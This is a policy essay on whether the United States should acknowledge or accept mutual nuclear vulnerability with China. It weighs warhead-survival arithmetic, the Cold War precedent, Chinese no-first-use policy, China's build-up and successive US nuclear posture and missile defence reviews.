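# Should the United States acknowledge mutual nuclear vulnerability with China?

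## What mutual vulnerability is, and what acknowledging it would mean

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which neither of two nuclear states can strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable from about the late 1960s. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, but for decades it had so few missiles able to reach American cities that the condition arguably did not hold between Washington and Beijing. China's build-up is changing that. For about twenty years Chinese strategists have asked the United States to state openly that the two countries are mutually vulnerable, but Washington has long resisted doing so (Talmadge 2019, *China and Nuclear Weapons*).

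The disagreement is mostly about what would follow if the United States acknowledged mutual vulnerability. Many US strategists openly call the condition a "fact of life", Santoro (2022) reports in *US-China Mutual Vulnerability*, a volume he edited for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. Yet US governments have declined to confirm or deny it, partly because they fear that confirming it would embolden China to use conventional force against American allies. In the same volume, Brad Roberts, then director of a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that the United States should accept mutual vulnerability. Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the United States should not even declare it.

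### The fact, the statement and the commitment

Mutual vulnerability exists when each side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This ability is called a second-strike capability, or assured retaliation. The other side's damage limitation threatens it. Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy can do in a nuclear war by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight.

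Damage limitation is different from deterrence, though people often confuse the two. Glaser and Fetter (2016), two American scholars who asked whether the United States should reject mutual assured destruction with China, distinguish them by the choice a leader faces. A leader deciding whether to start a conflict compares the risk of retaliation with doing nothing, and the likely loss of one city would rule out nearly any venture. A leader who believes that a massive attack may already be coming compares possibly suffering the enemy's first strike with certainly suffering a weakened second one. For that leader, a war that kills 10 to 40 million Americans is much better than one that kills 120 million, although nobody would knowingly accept either toll for a foreign-policy goal. The United States can therefore have a reason to want damage limitation even if China thoroughly deters it.

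Acknowledging vulnerability also differs from accepting it. Whether China could retaliate after an American first strike is a physical fact, whatever anyone announces. Acknowledging vulnerability means stating that fact, while accepting it also means committing not to try to escape it. For Roberts, acceptance means agreeing that the adversary should be confident it can retaliate, because it would then feel less pressure to shoot first in a crisis. It also means shaping American forces accordingly. He would have the United States limit its long-range conventional strike weapons and homeland missile defences so that together they could not deprive China of assured retaliation. He would keep a nuclear force "second to none" and the means to threaten whatever China's leaders value most.

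A president could acknowledge mutual vulnerability and still try to escape it, which Roberts lists as one of the alternatives to accepting it. Giving up on damage limitation would not oblige the United States to target cities, either. A May 2026 article in War on the Rocks recommends giving damage limitation less weight as a war aim, and points out that strikes on military forces would already punish an enemy immensely.

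### How many warheads would arrive

A simple sum shows what the physical fact depends on:

arriving warheads = force × share surviving a first strike × reliability − warheads intercepted

The United States has 44 interceptors able to engage intercontinental missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The Pentagon designed the system to stop a handful of North Korean or Iranian missiles. Any one interceptor may miss, so analysts usually assume operators would fire four or five at each warhead. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage at most 11 warheads. The table assumes, generously, that all 11 interceptions succeed. Its other inputs are illustrative, except for the 34 warheads in the middle row.

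| Chinese warheads at the start | Share surviving | Reliability | Warheads launched | Intercepted | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 80% | 1.6 | all | perhaps none |
| 34 | 25% | 80% | 6.8 | all | perhaps none |
| 400 | 25% | 80% | 80 | 11 | 69 |

In the late 1990s China had roughly twenty single-warhead intercontinental missiles, all in fixed silos. A force of 400 is a cautious figure for this decade, given that the Pentagon counted more than 600 operational Chinese warheads of all ranges in 2024. Interceptors would make little difference against a force of that size, because even with a perfect defence the United States would have to destroy about 93 per cent of the 400 before launch to limit the number arriving to ten.

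The middle row needs qualifying. Kristensen (2026), whose team publishes regular estimates of nuclear arsenals in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that only about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles as of January 2026, with considerable uncertainty. China has traditionally stored most of the rest separately, so in a surprise peacetime attack the relevant number might be much nearer to 34 than to 400. Glaser and Fetter set that scenario aside as politically implausible. They assume that an American strike would come during a severe crisis or a conventional war, after China had armed and dispersed its missiles. That seems reasonable, but it means that whether the United States is vulnerable depends on how early China raises its alert level.

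Published models use better inputs than the bottom row of the table, and their results are less reassuring. Glaser and Fetter started with China's 2015 force of about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. They expected the 20 or so in silos to be destroyed before launch and the 25 on road-mobile launchers to survive. At 80 per cent reliability, 20 of the survivors launch successfully. The United States fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 30 per cent chance of a hit, so about half the warheads, or ten, get through. If China adds decoys and attacks the tracking radars, most of the 20 get through.

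In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. An earlier article by Wu, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described this standard as "first strike uncertainty". It requires that an attacker never be confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely, but not that China be sure it could retaliate.

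*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later applied Wu's model to China's forces of 2025 and to a notional force for 2035. It found that China should expect none of its silo missiles to survive today, and no more than two or three in 2035 even if it fills its new silo fields with armed missiles. China's submarines are noisy and would probably have to stay in protected waters during a crisis, and their missiles cannot reach most of the United States from there. China would therefore have to rely mainly on its mobile launchers. If these were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them.

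CSIS infers that the United States and China lack mutual vulnerability, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers. A flawless defence would stop 11 of at most 29 warheads, so up to 18 would arrive, each with a yield of 425 kilotons by the same analysis. CSIS itself describes 30 such warheads as devastating for American cities. Its conclusion makes more sense as a judgement about the future, since advocates of larger missile defences, such as the planned Golden Dome, hope to stop an attack of that size.

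### Could the United States escape?

The case for escaping mutual vulnerability depends on being able to find China's mobile missiles. The usual evidence against it is the Gulf War of 1991, when American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks against some 30 Iraqi Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Glaser and Fetter concede that this comparison overstates how well China could hide its missiles. A Chinese mobile missile is ten times heavier than a Scud and travels with a convoy of support vehicles, American intelligence has had years to study how China operates its missiles, and an attacker using nuclear warheads needs to know only a missile's approximate location. Cheap imaging satellites make hiding harder still. But China can use tunnels, decoys, mountains and jamming, and it can build more launchers. Glaser and Fetter conclude that China would win the contest between hiding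 missiles and finding them if it took sensible precautions.

Green and Long (2017) reply that damage limitation is far more technically plausible than this over a long arms race. Later events lend their view some support. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers in June 2025, after years of infiltration and intelligence work. But that was a third of Iran's force, and in the illustration above a third is nowhere near enough. Nuclear weapons would be more effective than Israel's conventional ones, but the United States could not use its whole arsenal against China. CSIS assumes that half would have to stay in reserve against Russia, and judges damage limitation "a very difficult mission" despite China's weaknesses.

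Acton goes further in *Optimal Deterrence*, arguing that Chinese and Russian forces are too hard to destroy for the effort to yield any meaningful benefit. Roberts adds that even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would leave China other, slower ways to deliver a nuclear weapon.

Whether the United States can escape vulnerability depends on how much damage it wants to prevent. Glaser and Fetter use a range. The low end is ten medium-sized warheads hitting ten cities, which would wipe out economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce over a third of American output. The high end is the explosive equivalent of forty one-megaton weapons, enough to kill about a fifth of the population. In 2016 they thought that the United States could keep the damage below the high end but not below the low end, and that it was losing the ability to do even the former. Nothing published since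 gives a president good reason to expect to lose fewer than ten cities in a war in which China had dispersed its missiles. A lucky American strike might reduce the losses further, but no adviser could promise that.

### Costlow's objection

Advocates call a declaration of mutual vulnerability a recognition of reality, but Costlow thinks the discussion should first settle whose view of reality they mean. He asks whether China would be satisfied if ten warheads could reach the ten largest American cities, or whether it would want 20, 50 or 100. It might also want to threaten half the military bases that support American forces in the Pacific. He also asks whether the warheads are counted before or after an American first strike. If they are counted after, American offensive missiles threaten mutual vulnerability as much as interceptors do, and China could object to both.

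He adds that each government would gain by choosing its own threshold for vulnerability. Washington would say that putting one American city at risk is enough, which would make any further Chinese weapons look like a bid for advantage. Beijing would say that it must be certain of destroying a hundred cities, much of the American military and its command systems, which would make almost any American defence look like a breach.

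A second-strike capability is by definition what remains after a first strike, which answers the question about timing. Every model above counts the surviving weapons. Costlow is right that this makes American offensive forces relevant, and Roberts, who wants limits on conventional strike weapons, would agree.

The calculation only partly settles how many cities China must be able to hit. Sixty-nine arriving warheads would meet a threshold of ten, 20 or 50 cities, but not 100. Eighteen would meet only the threshold of ten. A low threshold is enough if the purpose is only to state a fact, and there is a good argument for one. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that ten bombs on ten cities "would be a disaster beyond history". An American official could truthfully say that China can do unacceptable harm without settling whether the right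 figure is 20 or 50.

The threshold matters for a commitment, because it determines which weapons are permissible. Suppose again that China can launch 80 warheads after a first strike. If it is entitled to land ten, the United States may stop 70 and, at four interceptors per warhead, may own 280 interceptors. If China is entitled to land 50, the limit falls to 120. If China insists on 100, the United States is in breach even with no defences. Costlow's objection is therefore weak against an acknowledgement but strong against acceptance, at least until the two governments negotiate a number. Wu's work gives some reason to hope that China would not ask for the maximum, since its leaders lived with a very low standard for decades. But China's arsenal was very small then, and its present build-up makes that past restraint a weaker guide.

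### The Soviet precedent

During the Cold War the threshold hardly mattered, because with thousands of warheads on each side, both countries were vulnerable by any plausible definition. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He could set the bar that high because, as the Soviet arsenal grew, the United States could not have limited its own losses even to that level. Yet Heather Williams argues in her chapter of the Pacific Forum volume that neither government ever explicitly accepted mutual vulnerability.

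She distinguishes three forms of acknowledgement. Tacit acknowledgement is made through conduct, by entering arms control agreements or building forces that are not meant to achieve superiority. Ambiguous acknowledgement consists of statements about the dangers of nuclear war that avoid terms such as "mutual vulnerability". Explicit acknowledgement uses the term or openly renounces nuclear superiority.

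Her first case is the Basic Principles of Relations, which Richard Nixon and the Soviet leadership signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Soviet foreign minister had given a draft to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, five weeks earlier. Kissinger kept it from the rest of the government, and Nixon's secretary of state still did not know it existed when Nixon reached Moscow. Nixon objected to a passage on the non-use of nuclear weapons because of how the allies would react, and it was removed. NATO's European members relied on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional attack was succeeding. Kissinger later recalled their fear that a lower risk of nuclear war would make conventional aggression more likely. The final text spoke of "peaceful coexistence" and rejected "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage". Some allies complained even about this wording,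 and both superpowers kept seeking an advantage.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went further in Geneva in November 1985, declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. At the same summit, Reagan told Gorbachev that there was "something uncivilized" about mutual assured destruction and defended his research programme for a missile shield meant to end it. Williams grants that the joint statement is explicit if read alone but calls it ambiguous in context. It may be simpler to say that Reagan acknowledged mutual vulnerability but refused to accept it.

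Roberts, by contrast, argues that the United States accepted the principle when it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also in May 1972, because by limiting defences the treaty "codified" mutual assured destruction. A decade of Soviet military build-up followed, as the Japanese analyst Sugio Takahashi has pointed out. Roberts has the stronger case on defences. The treaty was a binding promise to stay open to attack, which is a stronger commitment than any communiqué, and Costlow also treats it as the official position of both governments. But the treaty did not limit offensive weapons, and there Williams has the stronger case. The United States fitted more warheads to each missile, and in 1980 President Carter signed a directive calling for the ability to fight a nuclear war successfully if deterrence failed. A CIA assessment of 1982 found that Soviet leaders had not accepted mutual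 vulnerability as desirable or permanent. Both sides had limited their defences but kept trying to escape vulnerability through offensive weapons, and in 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty.

In the Soviet case, the closest thing to acceptance was thus a negotiated limit on particular weapons, which covered half the problem. Both statements Williams examines also came out of summits, near the start of longer arms control talks that gave them some content. As Santoro wrote in 2022, the United States and China have never had an arms control relationship. Without one, an American acknowledgement to Beijing would have no such talks to give it content.

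## What China asks for, and whether an acknowledgement would change its conduct

Instead of arms control talks, the United States and China held an unofficial dialogue about twice a year from 2004 to 2019, mostly in Beijing and Hawaii. It was a "track 1.5" dialogue, meaning that serving officials attended in a private capacity alongside scholars and retired officers. The US defence and state departments supported it, and the main Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the armed forces and the other with the foreign ministry. Santoro and Gromoll took part in many of the rounds and reviewed the series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020).

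The two sides needed four or five years to agree on what basic words meant. When an American spoke of strengthening deterrence, the Chinese looked alarmed, because "deterrence" suggested blackmail to them. "Strategic stability" caused more trouble. Americans generally use it to mean that neither side has much incentive to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race. The Chinese took it to cover the whole balance of power between the two countries, so to them an American who wanted stability might simply want to stop China's rise.

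### Trust first or dialogue first

Chinese participants also had a narrower fear, that the United States was seeking "absolute security". Santoro explains that they meant the option of neutralizing China's second-strike capability with a mix of nuclear and conventional weapons. According to Roberts, the conventional weapons particularly worry Beijing, because if American conventional missiles destroyed much of China's nuclear force but killed few people, Washington might not believe that China would retaliate by destroying American cities.

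As a remedy, they proposed a public American statement that the two countries are, and will remain, mutually vulnerable. The words "will remain" turn a statement of fact into a promise. China has therefore been asking for acceptance, though people on both sides often call it an acknowledgement. Costlow's objection about definitions applies in full to this request.

Chinese strategists said that the statement had to come first, to establish trust. China could then enter official talks, reveal more about its forces and eventually consider arms control. Washington wanted to talk first and let trust follow. Costlow thinks China's sequence is unworkable, because American officials need talks to find out what China means by "vulnerable". He also fears that a concession made just to start talks would invite further demands.

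It is not clear how firmly Beijing held to this order, and the missing statement was probably one obstacle among several. Santoro calls it the main sticking point for Chinese strategists. But Lewis Dunn, who wrote the Pacific Forum volume's chapter on how Washington might make the statement, recalls that Chinese participants usually said the time was "not ripe" for official talks and did not explain why when asked. After a friendly summit in 2013, many of them told the Americans that they would recommend official talks anyway. By 2021, Dunn reports, retired and serving Chinese officials were again signalling that Beijing was ready. The American side had by then suspended the unofficial series, after China had refused for years to move to official talks, failed to host the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019, and begun sending more junior people.

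### No first use

Chinese officials have also urged the United States to adopt a policy of no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that China is the only nuclear-armed state whose pledge is unconditional. Zhao also wrote the chapter on China in the Pacific Forum volume.

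A state that pledges not to use nuclear weapons first needs enough of them left after an attack to retaliate. If it doubts that it will have them, it has a reason to break the pledge in a crisis. China's pledge would be hardest to keep under conventional attack, because China could lose most of its nuclear missiles before the United States had used a nuclear weapon, and the pledge would forbid it to fire the rest. Roberts says that Chinese confidence in the policy has weakened because of a scenario like this, in which American strikes destroy so many missiles that interceptors can stop the remainder.

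Chinese writers use the same reasoning to justify secrecy. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired officer whom Costlow quotes, holds that no first use requires "technical opacity", because a small force that must ride out an attack is safer if the attacker does not know its size or location. This was a good argument when China had about twenty missiles in fixed silos. It is weaker now, because China could publish a total without revealing where any launcher is. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website about US-China relations, adds the Chinese view that equal transparency is unfair when the forces are so unequal. Zhao offers another explanation in his 2022 chapter. He argues that Beijing increasingly treats any disclosure of its nuclear deliberations as a risk because it has come to fear for the security of the regime itself.

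American strategists doubt China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, initially because nobody can verify it. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) reports that they tend to assume China, like any nuclear power, would threaten to escalate if it were losing a conventional war. China's newer forces add to the suspicion because they include regional missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. China may also be moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Masashi Murano, who wrote the volume's Japanese chapter, argues that missiles in fixed silos are so exposed that China would probably have to fire them early. Zhao replies that launch on warning is compatible with a purely retaliatory policy. He is right about the definition, but if China launched on a false warning, it would be the first to use nuclear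 weapons whatever its policy was.

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published the latest official statement, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It repeated the no-first-use pledge and promised to keep nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called it the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but found only a limited explanation of the build-up. It is unclear how large an arsenal the word "minimum" allows. In 2021, the editor of the *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper, argued that China must calculate its minimum differently now that the United States wants to "subdue" it.

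### The build-up

Murano puts China's arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2010, and Santoro uses a Federation of American Scientists estimate of 350 in March 2022. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600 in July 2026, with more in production. On these figures, China added roughly 12 warheads a year until 2022 and has added nearly 60 a year since. In 2021 the Pentagon projected at least 1,000 by 2030, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) still gives 1,000 as the expected figure. To reach it, China would have to add about 90 a year or more, which is faster than its pace since 2022.

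China's launchers have increased faster than its warheads. In 2021 analysts found more than 250 new silos under construction, probably for the DF-41, an intercontinental missile. Some sources credit the DF-41 with up to ten warheads, though Murano doubts that China has a warhead light enough for that. According to Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, US intelligence believes that a third of the silos at the new bases now hold missiles. If so, most are still empty, and China could still decide not to fill them.

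On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which China had never tested to its full range. From waters near China a JL-2 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam but not the continental United States, and the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced it on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. So the launch was probably more a demonstration than a sign of new capability. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts it as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024, and still considers China's motives for its nuclear expansion uncertain.

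The motives matter here, because an American statement could affect some of them and not others. Zhao has described several:

- **Fear of a disarming strike.** Missile defence, precision conventional weapons and better sensors all threaten China's ability to retaliate. But in a November 2021 essay for the *New York Times*, Zhao, in *Why Is China Building Up Its Nuclear Arsenal?*, argued that American missile defences had grown too gradually to explain so abrupt an expansion.
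- **Fear of limited nuclear use.** An assured second strike deters a massive attack, but it gives China few ways to answer a small one, for instance in a war over Taiwan. Chinese strategists have been interested since the 1980s in being able to respond at several levels of escalation.
- **Political pressure.** Chinese officials see American criticism over Hong Kong, Taiwan and human rights as an attempt to stop China's rise. Zhao thinks that Xi Jinping ordered the acceleration in March 2021 mainly because he feared that nuclear inferiority encouraged this hostility.
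- **Respect and freedom of action.** Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, called for 1,000 warheads in 2020 and argued that Washington would respect China as it respects Russia. Some Chinese experts also connect the expansion with the goal of taking Taiwan, by force if necessary.

### Would an acknowledgement slow it?

Zhao argues that an acknowledgement could ease the two fears. Many Chinese experts sincerely believe that the United States wants to be able to disarm China. If Washington conceded that it cannot, Beijing might worry less that a future president would threaten nuclear escalation in a conventional war, and feel less urgency about building forces to match the United States at every level. He thinks Washington would give up little by conceding this, because mainstream American experts already accept that China has a second-strike capability. In his 2021 essay, he also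 predicted that an acknowledgement could make possible arms control and cooperation on trade and cyberattacks.

The argument is more persuasive about China's fear of a disarming strike than about its fear of limited nuclear use. An American president could admit that China can destroy American cities and still consider using a few low-yield weapons against a Chinese invasion fleet. Only something close to a no-first-use pledge would address that fear, and American allies would find that much harder to accept than an acknowledgement. As for respect and freedom of action, an acknowledgement might make matters worse. Zhao himself warned in the essay that Beijing could conclude that its build-up had worked and that more weapons would bring more concessions.

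Costlow's strongest objection is that the lack of a US acknowledgement cannot explain a sudden change in China's behaviour, because it is not new. The United States has never acknowledged mutual vulnerability with China, yet the Chinese arsenal grew slowly for decades. Since the end of the Cold War, the United States has also cut its own arsenal by more than 80 per cent and kept its homeland missile defences small.

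One possible reply is that Beijing came to read American silence differently. Warhead counts leave out the conventional missiles, sensors and cyber weapons that Chinese analysts fear, and relations between the two governments became far more hostile. A refusal that Beijing could overlook in 1995 might look like part of a plan in 2020. This answers Costlow's logic, since an unchanged policy can have a new effect in new circumstances, but it also weakens the case for an acknowledgement. In a 2022 chapter, Zhao attributes China's darker view of American intentions much more to disputes over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and human rights than to any nuclear policy. If he is right, a statement about nuclear weapons would not address the main cause of China's distrust.

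The idea that a statement could change China's conduct has had one partial test. In 2021 Zhao hoped that American and Chinese leaders would jointly repeat Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration against nuclear war. The five recognised nuclear powers, including both countries, did so in January 2022, and China has added roughly 250 warheads since. This is weak evidence, because the statement did not mention mutual vulnerability and was not a bilateral commitment, but it does not support the expectation that words alone would slow the build-up. The repeated American assurances that missile defence is not aimed at China do not support it either, since Costlow and Zhao agree that they have failed to persuade Beijing.

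Zhao also doubted in 2022 whether the two governments would mean the same thing by the promise. Chinese experts expect it to include respect for China's "core interests", but Beijing has not said what that would require. He raised three particular problems:

- The security of Communist Party rule is a core interest, so China might expect Washington to stop criticising it over human rights. Zhao points out that mutual vulnerability never spared Moscow such criticism.
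- Unification with Taiwan is another. Keeping the United States out of a war over the island may be an important reason why Beijing wants mutual vulnerability at all, whereas Washington would probably want Chinese military restraint in return for accepting it.
- China fears that interceptors meant for North Korean missiles would also work against its own. Zhao could not tell whether Beijing thinks Washington has any right to defend itself against North Korea.

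Zhao expects each side to accuse the other of breaking the promise unless they resolve these questions first. He therefore wants talks before formal acceptance, which is closer to Washington's preferred sequence than to Beijing's. In the 2021 essay he also suggested that China might offer steps such as confidence-building measures with American allies or a pledge not to use force in territorial disputes.

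Roberts favours acceptance but expects it to do little to reassure China. He thinks a clear answer might have had some value in 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, particularly if later administrations had repeated it. By 2022 American assurances had little credibility in Beijing, and China's leaders had made up their minds about the United States and invested heavily in weapons accordingly. He quotes Xi's remark that "the East is rising while the West is declining" and doubts that a leader who believes this wants to defuse an arms race. He thinks an answer still has some value for Xi's successors, or for Xi himself if an arms race proves harder to manage than he imagined. But Roberts's main reason for acceptance is that the United States needs to decide for itself what it is competing for.

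In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published in September 2026, Zhao sees little prospect of early arms control agreements. He thinks progress depends more on whether each government aligns its policies with its stated aim of preventing nuclear war. He explains that Chinese analysts judge whether a state's nuclear strategy is aggressive by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. The United States keeps the option of first use and openly values damage limitation, so Chinese analysts see its strategy as aggressive by both criteria. American officials regard damage limitation as ordinary prudence. An acknowledgement that left both policies in place would give Chinese analysts little reason to change their minds.

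An acknowledgement alone would therefore probably do little to slow China's build-up. It might slightly reduce one Chinese fear. The effect would be larger if the United States also changed its forces and plans, but that would go beyond acknowledging vulnerability to accepting it, and acceptance is hard to define.

### Getting something for it

Dunn assumes that Washington has decided to make the statement and compares five ways of doing so. He counts restraint in American behaviour as part of the statement.

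| How Washington makes the statement | Likely effect in Beijing | What Washington gets |
|---|---|---|
| A mid-level official includes it in routine testimony | Little reassurance | Probably nothing |
| A cabinet secretary makes it, or the Pentagon puts it in a Nuclear Posture Review, its periodic statement of nuclear policy | A clearer signal of intent | No assured return |
| The two governments include it in a joint announcement of official nuclear talks | Clearer again, because negotiators can settle what it means | The official dialogue it has long wanted |
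| The two presidents include it in a summit statement | More credible still | Xi's personal commitment, which would allow lower officials to cooperate |
| Negotiators make it an early result of official talks | One part of a package that can include other things China wants | Specific measures to reduce nuclear risks, if the talks succeed |

A more prominent statement would reassure Beijing more but also provoke more opposition in Congress and among allies. Dunn prefers to make the statement an early result of official talks, where other gains could help answer the critics. A Chinese participant in the project's workshops also thought this route the most promising. It is the slowest of the five routes, and China might not agree to the talks at all.

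Dunn would ask for several things in return, including a mutual pledge of "no first strategic attacks" and information about where China's build-up will end. The pledge would cover nuclear first use as well as conventional, cyber and space attacks on the other side's nuclear forces, so it would address the conventional disarming strike that China fears. On the build-up, China could promise not to reach American and Russian levels, name a maximum number of warheads, or describe its planned forces in more detail. Dunn concedes that a statement alone would almost certainly not secure this. Washington would have to offer limits on its missile defences or long-range conventional weapons, perhaps in exchange for limits on China's hypersonic missiles or its nuclear modernisation.

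Dunn's tests of success vary with the method. For a unilateral statement, the main test is whether Congress and the allies stay fairly quiet, which has nothing to do with Chinese conduct. For a negotiated statement, the minimum is "meaningful" dialogue, in which Chinese officials go beyond their talking points, and Dunn trusts American participants to recognise it. That standard is too easy to meet. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the track-1.5 meetings became unusually frank within three to five years, yet they produced neither lasting official talks nor any limit on Chinese forces.

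Dunn proposes better practical tests, which are whether China will agree to a joint working group on how a crisis could turn nuclear, explain where its build-up will end, and eventually accept limits on it. If China will not negotiate on any of these, the attempt has failed. Dunn would therefore have Washington say now that it is willing to discuss accepting mutual vulnerability, but withhold the statement of acceptance until the talks produce some first measures.

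## How US governments have answered

No US administration has publicly made even that offer. Since 2010 Washington has instead used the phrase "strategic stability" with Beijing and, for most of that time, assured it that the United States does not intend its homeland missile defences to defeat China's deterrent. Neither amounts to accepting mutual vulnerability, and the second Trump administration has dropped the assurance.

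### "Strategic stability" in 2010

Before 2010, the US government had not decided how to deal with China's nuclear forces. A Council on Foreign Relations task force noted in 2009 that it was still an open question whether to deter China like a smaller Russia or defend against it like a bigger North Korea. The choice matters because relying on deterrence would imply that the United States could not stop Chinese retaliation, whereas building defences would imply that it hoped to.

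The Obama administration grouped China with Russia. In its missile defence review of February 2010, it called strategic stability with China "as important to this Administration as maintaining strategic stability with other major powers". In its Nuclear Posture Review that April, it committed to maintaining "stable strategic relationships" with both countries. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report*, this resolved the task force's question.

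The 2010 posture review settled China's category but little else. Two days after it came out, Russia and the United States signed New START, a treaty with equal limits on their long-range forces. China received only an invitation to talk. The review committed Washington to seek stable relations with China and to discuss each side's nuclear policies. The administration did not write that China could retaliate after an American first strike, promise not to undermine that ability, or define stability. Twelve years later, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022) that neither government had defined what it might mean by either term.

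Chinese participants in one round of the unofficial talks read the phrase generously, as "a key indicator of readiness to concede mutual vulnerability", according to a Pacific Forum record. They also recognised that Americans disagreed about this and that the position might not last.

Their caution was justified even while Obama was in office. In June 2013 his administration published a summary of new guidance for nuclear planners. It repeated the commitment to strategic stability with China and also required the armed forces to keep "significant counterforce capabilities". Counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, is the offensive half of damage limitation. The administration evidently saw no contradiction, which suggests that it never meant "stability" as a promise to stay vulnerable.

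### The advisers who used the words

The International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the State Department then chaired by former defence secretary William Perry, did recommend the statement China wanted. In a draft dated 23 May, reported by the trade publication Inside Defense, the board advised Washington to declare mutual nuclear vulnerability with China a "fact of life", as an alternative to investing in offensive and defensive forces designed to negate China's arsenal. The draft therefore went beyond acknowledging vulnerability, since accepting it would mostly mean forgoing such forces.

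The board kept the phrase "a fact of life for both sides" in its 2012 recommendation. Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons, quotes the recommendation in *U.S.-China Nuclear Dialogues*. It also cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who argued that refusing to recognise mutual vulnerability "essentially blocks a productive dialogue" with China's leaders.

The recommendation was independent advice, not government policy. *Mutual Assured Stability* (2012), another report by the International Security Advisory Board from the same year, opens with a disclaimer that its views "do not represent official positions or policies" of the State Department or any other part of the government. The board has no authority over the Pentagon, which plans the nuclear forces, and no official had to reply to it in public. The phrase would have become policy only if the president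 had adopted it, or if the Pentagon and the White House had agreed on it for a posture review, and neither happened. Beijing could cite the report as proof that a former defence secretary thought the statement reasonable, but could not hold Washington to it.

A posture review has more authority than that, though less than a treaty. It sets out the policy of one administration, and the next one can drop a sentence without explaining why.

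### The posture reviews of 2018 and 2022

In its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, the first Trump administration left out the sentence that had put stability with China on a par with stability with other major powers. It wrote that it did not want to regard Russia or China as an adversary and sought stable relations with both, and it repeated the American wish for a nuclear dialogue with Beijing. Behind the new tone was a complaint that the United States had deployed no new nuclear capabilities for over two decades, which is among the passages collected in *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (Erickson, 2018).

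The 2018 review's discussion of China mostly concerns deterrence. The administration wanted to stop Beijing from concluding that it could gain from a limited nuclear strike, and it promised to keep the ability to inflict "intolerable damage" in response. It also wanted to limit damage in a regional war by finding and targeting the mobile missiles of "regional adversaries", but it did not specify whether these included China. Since mobile launchers are the part of China's force most likely to survive a first strike, a Chinese planner would have assumed that they were targets.

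The Biden administration revived "strategic stability" as a general aim in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and listed mutual restraint among the subjects it was ready to discuss with Beijing. By then China's build-up was the main concern, and the administration warned that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear rivals. If deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the war with the least possible damage and on the best achievable terms. The administration did not say whether this would mean showing restraint or destroying Chinese missiles before launch.

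All three reviews thus commit Washington to seeking stable relations and to talking. None rules out an attempt to escape vulnerability.

### What the missile defence assurance covered

The assurance about missile defence was more specific. It appears in the missile defence reviews, and its strength has varied with the administration.

| Document | Could homeland defences stop a Chinese attack? | Does Washington intend them to? |
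|---|---|---|
| 2010 review (Obama) | Not a large-scale one | No |
| 2019 review (Trump) | Not stated, but the United States relies on deterrence against China's long-range missiles | They are for "rogue states" such as North Korea, but would engage a missile from any source as far as feasible |
| 2022 review (Biden) | No | No |
| January 2025 order (Trump) | Not yet | Yes |

The 2010 version has the clearest diplomatic purpose. The Obama administration wrote that the homeland system "is not intended to affect the strategic balance" with Russia or China and could not cope with a large-scale attack from either. But it also said the United States would use the system against a limited launch from any source. This exception covers the case China fears most. After an American first strike, China might retaliate with only a handful of warheads, which would ordinarily count as a limited launch.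 In 2010 the United States had 30 interceptors, enough to engage seven warheads at four interceptors each.

So the assurance covered an intact Chinese force, which did not need it, but not a damaged one. It also addressed only defences, whereas China worries about interceptors combined with offensive strikes. Finally, it described only present intentions, and the Obama administration refused to negotiate limits on missile defence. In 2019 the Trump administration wrote that it would accept no limits on defences against rogue states.

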